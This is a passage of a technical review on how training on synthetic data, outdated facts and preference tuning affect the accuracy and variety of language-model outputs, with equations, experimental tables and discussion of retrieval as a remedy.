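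Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with Turgeman and Tirer because the two papers make different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the difference D fixed regardless of the amount of data. In Turgeman and Tirer's lineage, every round of fresh data also improves the model that generates the next synthetic batch, so both the difference and the floor shrink. If models make errors only because they have seen too few examples, Turgeman and Tirer's optimistic result is the better guide. If models have a persistent bias, such as the blur in diffusion models or a tendency that every generation shares, strong collapse is more relevant. Real language models probably have both kinds of error, and theory alone can't determine the proportions.

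### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse":

1. a catastrophic rise in average loss on real data
2. any rise in that loss
3. a rise without limit over the generations
4. a loss of variance until outputs are nearly identical
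5. a change in how fast performance improves with more data
6. the disappearance or blending of whole categories
7. the disappearance of rare cases
8. the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain.

The 64% increase under accumulation counts as collapse by the second definition but not by the third, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues use. Strong collapse fits the fifth definition. Alemohammad and colleagues reported an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

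The definitions can also give different results within one experiment. In the repeated Gaussian fits of Shumailov and colleagues, the variance shrinks and the curve moves ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows without limit only because the centre drifts, not because the tails are lost.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize many of the alarming results as unrealistic, because they depend on replacement and no developer is known to delete all its human data after each release. Training sets have instead grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. The researchers conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic scenarios by continuing their current practices.

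This is convincing for the first and third definitions but much less so for the seventh. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the threat to rare data as real, and the face generator lost glasses under accumulation, the regime they consider realistic. They also accept that the supply of training data will eventually run out. A growing token count doesn't mean that human text is growing at the same rate, and an archive contains only what people had written by the time it was made. Their argument therefore shows that collapse is avoidable if developers keep their archives and continue to find human data, but not that they will find enough.

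### What the newest models show

If synthetic text were seriously damaging the largest models, their pretraining loss should stop falling or start to rise. Cotra and Denain estimate that the fall in OpenAI's loss has sped up about sevenfold since February 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so improvements at that stage can't be hiding a decline in what models learn from text.

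This is good evidence against catastrophic collapse in the data these companies use, but much weaker evidence about whether synthetic data helped. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released two years of ordinary research progress at once, together with a large increase in computing power. On this reading, the sudden acceleration reflects a backlog, and the models might have improved even more with better data. Nobody outside the companies can compare these models with otherwise identical ones trained without synthetic text.

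The choice of test also matters. Models can check the code they write by running it, so synthetic code may be more reliable than synthetic history or medicine. If AI models wrote some of the code in OpenAI's sample, newer models might also predict it well because they write similar code.

A model's average loss can easily hide the disappearance of rare facts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on rare facts, and that a new model gives the right token a probability of 1% where its predecessor gave 50%. The new model has practically lost those facts, but its average loss rises by only ln(50)/10,000, or about 0.0004. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement of 0.156 a year, less than a day of progress would offset this rise, assuming that the company also measures loss in natural logarithms per token.

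Yu and Xiong's experiments with rewritten documents don't settle the matter either, because they didn't follow a lineage of models over several generations. A better test would train lineages that differ only in their share of synthetic data, group facts by how often they appear in human text, and compare successive models on each group. Le's comparison of rare and frequent words in OPT-125m is a small-scale version of such a test.

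## When the world changes: accurate copies of outdated facts

Keeping old data protects a lineage against forgetting, but only as long as the data are still true. Suppose a developer keeps 20 yearly batches of human text, all the same size and all correct when written, and 5% of facts change each year. Only about 64% of the statements in this archive would still be true. If a company replaced its chief executive five years ago, about three quarters of the archive's statements about who runs the company would name somebody else. This problem, called staleness, can occur even if every model copies its data accurately.

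### Two kinds of loss in one equation

Le's formula for drift with migration needs only one more factor to cover staleness as well as imperfect copying. As before, φ is the chance that fresh data supply an answer and σ the chance that copying otherwise passes it on. A copied answer must now also still be true (probability 1 − u), so the share of right answers, q, follows

q_{t+1} = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q_t,

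and settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

When copying is perfect (σ = 1), (1 − u)q* equals the accuracy of a copier in Rogers' model when a share φ of the population explores. Because u measures changes per generation, it also depends on how often developers release a new model.

A second equation tracks z, the share of questions to which the lineage gives an answer that used to be right:

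z_{t+1} = (1 − φ)σ(u · q_t + z_t).

Outdated answers come from right answers that have just changed and from older outdated answers that the lineage is still copying. They disappear when fresh data supply the new answer or when copying loses the old one. The equation is an approximation for small u. With φ = 0.3, the two equations give these long-run shares:

| Rate of change (u) | Fidelity of copying (σ) | Right | Outdated | Missing |
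|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 68% | 32% | 0% |

When the world changes faster, the lineage answers as many questions as before but gets more of them wrong, because right answers become outdated. Better copying preserves true and false answers alike, so outdated answers rise from 21% to 32% in the last row. More fresh data raises the share of right answers and lowers the share of outdated ones. If φ were 0.5 and σ were still 0.9, 78% of answers would be right and 13% outdated at u = 0.2.

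### An invented world of 2,000 people

To test the equations on facts that could not have been in OPT-125m's pretraining data, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The human text used 16 sentence patterns to state where they lived. The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each training set, the next 800 a few times and the remaining 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u.

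The experiment combined five rates of change with three fresh shares (10%, 30% and 50%). Each generation started from the pretrained weights in half of these lineages and from the previous generation's weights in the other half. Le ran each combination three times and added lineages trained only on fresh text for comparison, for a total of 105 lineages of ten generations each. Le gave each model openings such as "X lives in" and recorded the city to which it assigned the highest probability. An answer counted as outdated if the person had lived in that city in an earlier generation but no longer did.

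With 30% fresh data, the averages for generations 6 to 10 were as follows, with the share of outdated answers in brackets:

| Rate of change (u) | Restarting | Inheriting | Only fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% right (0%) | 65% right (0%) | 55% right |
| 0.05 | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 0.4 | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

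Faster change made the copying lineages less accurate at every share of fresh data, but it hardly affected the accuracy of lineages trained only on fresh text. At u = 0.2, the copying lineages got 59% right when 50% of their data was fresh and 16% right when 10% was fresh.

Some of the outdated answers were probably random guesses that happened to match a former home. At u = 0.4, a person has had about three former homes by the later generations, so a model that picks a wrong city at random will name one of them about 6% of the time. This is enough to explain the outdated answers of the lineages trained only on fresh text, which never exceeded 3%. It could also explain well over half of the 8% among restarting lineages, but less than a quarter of the 21% among inheriting ones. The evidence for staleness is therefore much stronger where models inherit their weights.

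Le also measured φ and σ in the restarting lineages whose world never changed, and used them to predict results in the changing worlds. The experiment had set u, so the predictions had no free parameters. For people mentioned a few times, the predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 percentage points on average and 6.0 at worst, and the predicted share of outdated answers by 1.5 on average and 5.2 at worst. For the least-mentioned people, the average errors were 0.9 and 2.5 points, respectively. Outdated answers make up at most a tenth of the total there, so this part of the test is weaker than the small 2.5-point error suggests. The method failed for the 200 most prominent people, with errors of up to 70 points, because the models barely forgot them in the unchanging world and Le could not separate φ from σ.

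The experiment used OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards, gave each person only one attribute, and had only three runs per condition. It may also exaggerate staleness, because the fresh text about its invented world mentioned people equally often whether or not they had moved. Journalists write much more about a new prime minister than about one who is still in office, so real fresh data are more likely to include the facts that have changed, at least the prominent ones.

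### Memory that helps and misleads

In every condition, models that inherited weights were more accurate than models that restarted, but their advantage shrank from 46 percentage points in an unchanging world to 16 at u = 0.4. At the fastest rate of change, about 29% of the inheriting models' wrong answers had once been correct, compared with 9% for restarting models.

Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory, which keeps outdated facts along with true ones. The equations describe lineages with inherited weights poorly because they assume that knowledge passes between generations only as text. A model in such a lineage also keeps knowledge in its weights, where fresh text can overwrite an old value directly.

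Larger experiments with real web text suggest the same trade-off. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 3 billion weights on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024 in sequence, with each round starting from the previous round's model. When half of each round's text came from older snapshots and the size of the weight updates shrank over time, the models predicted web text about as well as models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation.

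However, old text helped only with some subjects. When Li and colleagues spread each round's training evenly over all the snapshots so far, the models got better at predicting NumPy's documentation but worse at predicting PyTorch's. NumPy is a software library from 1995, while PyTorch dates from 2016. The models' excess log-perplexity, compared with a reference model trained on all snapshots together, fell from 0.070 to 0.038 for NumPy and rose from about zero to 0.119 for PyTorch. Older snapshots also helped with mathematics questions and hurt with programming questions on Stack Overflow. A developer who wants to limit both forgetting and staleness therefore can't use one ratio of old to new text for every subject.

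A single update seems to do little harm. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on web pages crawled after their original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five also improved on earlier news, probably because most pages in a new crawl come from addresses that were crawled before. But these averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 26% and from right to wrong on 9%. The researchers tested only one update per model, so they could not see whether such losses build up over a lineage.

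### New words without new truths

Staleness almost disappeared when Le replaced the invented facts with ordinary prose. In one experiment, the "world" was a window of 3,000 sentences that slid through Darwin's and Melville's books, and trigram models were measured by how many of the window's rare words they covered, relative to an entirely fresh training set. With 30% fresh data, they covered 81% as many when the window stood still and 70% as many when all of it was replaced in each generation. Keeping coverage at 80% required raising the fresh share from about 30% to 45%.

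That happened because the models were missing new words. It looks like staleness, but hardly any of the old words had become wrong. When the whole window moved on, 56% of its rare words had not occurred in the previous window, so the copied text could not contain them. The simulation of random drift, again with no parameters to adjust, predicted the coverage to within one percentage point in all 15 combinations of speed and fresh share.

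The negative results were even clearer for OPT-125m. On Wikipedia text with 30% fresh data, its coverage of rare words was 69.8% when the window stood still and 70.0% when the window moved on completely each time, a difference well within chance. The result was similar for the research abstracts, dated January 2023 to October 2026, on which Le had compared restarting with inheriting. Moving on to new abstracts in every generation made rare words only about 4% less probable for restarting models, relative to models trained on fresh text alone, and slightly more probable for inheriting models.

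This result is plausible because an abstract about a new method seldom contradicts one about an older method. The measures would also have missed most stale statements, because a sentence that names last year's prime minister still uses current vocabulary. Perplexity on new text would miss most of them too. Staleness shows up in questions whose single correct answer has changed, such as who holds an office, what a product costs or which drug doctors recommend.

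### Old and new answers in the same weights

Large models train on text from many years, so they can learn both the old answer and the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or football coach. When asked who held the post, with no date given, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53 to 54% of cases.

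Models sometimes favoured the old name even though they could produce the new one. Adding a date to the question recovered the new name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. These recoveries made up 4 to 10% of all the changes where a model could produce the new name. The remedy is simple, but it applies to only a minority of outdated answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports experiments from 2026 that taught models twenty invented facts in sequence. A model that had stopped giving an earlier answer sometimes still assigned it a raised probability, which suggests why old and new answers can coexist.

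Users can't tell from a model's confidence that an answer is out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing error-detection methods on six models, and most of these methods relied on how uncertain a model is. Given one fact that had changed since training and one that had not, they picked out the changed one 49 to 57% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A detector trained on the models' internal activity achieved 83 to 95%. The models have no information about the changes, so the detector must be picking up signs that a fact was likely to change.

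### What search can and can't fix

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. In terms of Le's equation, retrieval supplies fresh data when a question is asked, without waiting for the next generation of models.

Web search helps a great deal with outdated facts. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 simple questions whose answers had changed since training. With built-in search, the models answered 61 to 71% correctly. They didn't search on 6 to 13% of the questions, and got none of those right. The same models reached 85 to 91% when a separate program ran a Google search for every question and gave them a summary of the top two results. Much of the error with built-in search therefore came from how the models searched.

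Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that it also matters whether a model reads the pages it finds. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. Across seven model set-ups, answers based only on search-result extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions might explain some of this gap, but a direct test suggests that reading the page helps. One model accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

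Models that can search still struggle with harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on fast-changing subjects. Experts had refined some of the questions until leading models failed them. Search raised the score of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 49% to 70%. The most common failure of the two best models was to find all the necessary evidence but answer wrongly because other pages contradicted it. Kale instead attributes most errors to poor searches and poor sources, partly because Kale counts an outdated page as a poor source, while Hu and colleagues count it as a distraction if the search also found the right page.

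A retrieved page is a copy, and it can be older than the model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as medical advice that authorities later withdrew. They asked models questions that the models could answer correctly unaided, and added a genuine but outdated document. Without being told to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they were using what they read without judging whether it still applied. These rates cover only cases in which the search returned an outdated page and nothing newer, so they don't show how often users get such answers.

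Ranking newer documents higher reduced these errors by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were reliable. Telling the models the dates of the document and the question made little difference. But after Ahmed and colleagues stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases they tried. An old web page won't contain that information unless somebody adds it later.

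## How preference tuning reduces the variety of model outputs

Preference tuning can also make AI models lose answers that are neither rare nor outdated. If raters like one good answer slightly better than another, the tuned model may almost never give the second. This does no harm when a question has one right answer, but jokes, slogans and research ideas have many good ones. Later models trained on this output learn from a narrower range of answers than people wrote.

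### From comparisons to an optimum

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry rule:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under this rule, a reward gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters choose A and 45% choose B.

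Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the tuned model's, training maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight.

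The best possible π has a simple form. Let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The first term is the same for every π, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore π* itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

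### How a slight preference becomes a near-monopoly

For any two answers, Z cancels out:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Suppose that a model is equally likely to give A or B before tuning, and that raters prefer A 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. If β is 0.05, the tuned model is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely to give A as B, so it gives A 98% of the time. If β is 1, it gives A 55% of the time, matching the raters. At low β, preference tuning therefore exaggerates the majority's preference, much as conformist copying does.

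The effect is stronger with more alternatives. Before tuning, a model might be equally likely to tell any of ten jokes, each with a reward 0.05 lower than the one before. Only 51% of raters would prefer each joke to the next, and 39% would prefer the tenth to the first. At β = 0.05, the tuned model tells the first joke 63% of the time, the second 23%, and the tenth about once in 13,000 attempts.

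The formula never reduces a probability to exactly zero if the starting model could produce the answer, but this guarantee is of little practical use. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes it as proof that the penalty prevents collapse, yet if a successor trained on 10,000 of these jokes, there would be a 46% chance that the tenth was missing. Developers also often use a much smaller β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that with the common value of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely under the starting model. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so real models are less extreme.

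### Is the objective to blame, or the raters?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few kinds of answer, results from the training objective itself. The objective's optimum is narrow, so more data or better optimisation would only bring the model closer to it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the way training steers the model's distribution, π, towards its target, π*. Standard training minimises the "reverse" divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which mainly penalises answers that are unlikely under the target, so the model can settle on one kind of good answer and ignore the others. The "forward" divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), penalises leaving any of them out. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a model flexible enough to match the target closely can do so with either divergence, so its output will still be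 narrow if the target is narrow.

GX-Chen and colleagues also examined a different change, which reverses the penalty for leaving the starting model, from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π). This forward penalty changes the target itself. In the two-answer example, B's final share would be:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 11% |
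| 0.01 | 2 in a billion | 2% |

The penalty's direction affects how much of the losing answer survives, but a weak penalty lets one answer dominate either way.

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one run ended with a single answer, usually 1, which was already more likely in the starting model. The formula explains why tuning doesn't make the two answers more equally likely, but not why some runs settled on 2. The training process must therefore add some narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximising average reward, which the penalty only resists.

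An objective that magnifies small gaps still needs gaps to magnify. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, raters supply them by favouring familiar text, which is easier to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

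π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, the bias has an effect like sampling at a low temperature. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the starting model's probabilities are raised to the power of 3 and rescaled to sum to 1, so a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 77–23.

To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Some of the more typical answers may have been clearer, though equally correct, in which case the raters were right to prefer them. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the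 formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

A difference in reward between two answers may not reflect anyone's preference. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and compared them with the scores of leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings much less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. An error of 0.2 in a reward model's score has the same effect on the output as a real preference of that size.

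Some of the narrowing happens before preference tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with a published version for each training stage. Their score is one minus the average similarity between poems that continue the same opening, as a percentage. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, so typicality bias in comparisons can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also cite evidence that rigid chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, restrict variety further. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too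 much and too little variety.

### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models trained with RLHF gave less varied output than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and many other later papers start from this result. It concerned variety within one model, which is separate from variety between models. If ten models each repeated a different joke, no single model's output would vary, but a user could still find a new joke by switching models.

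Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts taken from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, at temperature 1. To score similarity, they used a separate program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

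These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same prompt have to be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, between 0.1 and 0.2, and they acknowledge in their revised text that this isn't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in the original answers, using pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. By comparison, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 in the original study's test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

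The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which seemed to produce two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, while the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Among the original answers they could obtain, 90.2% used a river. One metaphor therefore dominates, followed by a long tail that comes mostly from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how similar the models' answers generally are.

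Neither study shows that the models' answers vary less than people's, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of what the paid participants sent in.

A third quantity is variety across the people who use AI. Nobody can judge it from a single conversation, because a person who receives a good metaphor has no reason to suspect that thousands of others received the same one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two experiments from 2024 in which AI help made people's writing more alike. In one, by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, so each writer had a reason to use the help even though it made the group's stories more similar.

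### When less variety is better

Some of the variety that tuning removes consists of wrong answers. If a model gives the right date of a treaty 60% of the time and one of a dozen wrong dates otherwise, tuning that raises the figure to 98% reduces variety and helps users. Some narrowing may even benefit reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In tests on mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better than the forward one, probably because the forward one kept outputs more random than was useful. Researchers who measured only how much outputs differ would count these improvements as losses.

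Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, therefore count only differences that would matter to a user. Two answers belong to the same class if somebody who had seen one would gain nothing from the other, such as two stories with the same plot and different names. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with human labels on 79% of the rest. They then sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models, using 1,100 prompts, and also scored usefulness with a reward model:

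utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) · Σ p^(i−1) · uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the quality of the ith answer on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if it falls in the same class as an earlier answer, and p = 0.8 is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
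|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers, but many were poor. The small Gemma model's answers were both varied and useful, so their extra variety wasn't just noise. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. This is some evidence that models give less varied answers than people do, although it comes from one small group, and all the models in the study are now old. The utility score also treats a repeated answer as worthless, which makes more sense for requests for jokes than for medical advice.

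### When tuned output becomes training data

Users select outputs even without a formal tuning stage. Midjourney, an image service, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the chosen pictures, and later generators can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. In each round the model draws K candidates, a user picks candidate x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), and the next model learns from the picks alone. If K is very large, the next model is

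p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) under p_t.

After t rounds, picking favourites multiplies the original probability of each output x by exp(t · r(x)) and rescales. This is the preference-tuning optimum with β = 1/t, so 20 rounds have the same effect as one round of tuning at β = 0.05. If two pictures start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.2, their shares after 20 rounds are 98% and 2%. With four candidates per round, as on Midjourney, the favourite still reaches about 95%. Picking favourites is a form of payoff-biased copying in which the payoff is popularity.

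Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where Var is the variance among the model's current outputs and r_max is the highest reward available. The increase stops only when the variance is zero, which means that every output has the maximum reward. Outputs that tie for the maximum all survive in their original proportions. But the proof assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly, and with finite samples, drift would gradually remove some of those as well.

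Adding real data to each training set changes the outcome. If the two pictures are equally common in real data and K is very large, the favourite settles at 79% when the real share f of each training set is 10%, and at 61% when f is 30%. The average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, so the model keeps some of the improvement people selected for. An experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) fits this account. An image generator retrained on curated pictures produced more and more aeroplanes, the favoured category, and adding real pictures moved its output back towards the true proportions. A small amount of real data didn't protect it against users who deliberately made misleading choices.

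The same arithmetic applies to tuned models and the web. Suppose that people's answers to a question are evenly split between A and B, that tuned models answer A 98% of the time, and that models write a quarter of the next training corpus. A's share of that corpus is then 62%. A new model trained on it and tuned to the same preferences answers A 99% of the time, which leaves A's share of the following corpus at 62%. A's share settles quickly as long as people's own answers stay evenly split, but not if people start to follow the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related case, in which exposure to model output also changes what people like, and identifies drifting preferences as a risk in addition to lost diversity.

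### Ways to recover variety, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. In a method they call verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They argue that the model favors the most typical reply, which is the most typical joke when the prompt asks for one joke but a range of jokes when it asks for a distribution. In creative writing, the method raised their variety score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. With the final Tulu 3 model, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, so tuning had made many alternatives unlikely without erasing them.

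Much of this benefit may come from asking for more than one answer. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists of five and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the probabilities made more difference (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from requesting probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the correct ones when asked simply for all of them and 87% when asked for answers with probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. Lists somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially from smaller models.

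When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request to ask a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how many independent ways its answers differed rose from 17 to 29. For all 15 models pooled, it rose from 44 to 120. The more varied wording didn't necessarily bring more ideas. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify about doubled.

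Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including favoring rare but good answers when choosing training examples and adding rewards for novelty and surprise. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that replacing the KL penalty with other divergences can increase variety but make the model follow preferences less well.

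GX-Chen and colleagues change the optimum itself. They choose a threshold for a good answer and a reference answer z above it, normally the good answer that the starting model finds most likely. Every good answer then gets the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

In the formula for π*, the last term cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers become equally likely. A small chat model trained this way gave 4.1 or 4.6 distinct answers per prompt, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard methods. The margins of error were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is convincing, and the average difference in meaning between answers didn't improve. Scores from a second reward model also rose. In a search for drug molecules, the method found 6,834 good candidates instead of 6,569, but they fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 instead of 67).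 The method's success depends heavily on the threshold, because an answer that barely passes becomes as likely as the best.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes final probabilities proportional to rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8 would then appear 56% and 44% of the time. These methods differ in their target amount of variety. Equal probabilities suit a search for new molecules, but a simulated opinion survey should match the proportions among real people, and someone asking for a diagnosis mostly wants the most likely one.

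Variety can also make model output better training material. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 mathematics problems, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Before fine-tuning, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems requested in lists raised it to 34.3%. The average reached 37.5% when the lists also gave a probability for each problem and were requested over several turns of a conversation.

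## Filters, verifiers and exploration by the models themselves

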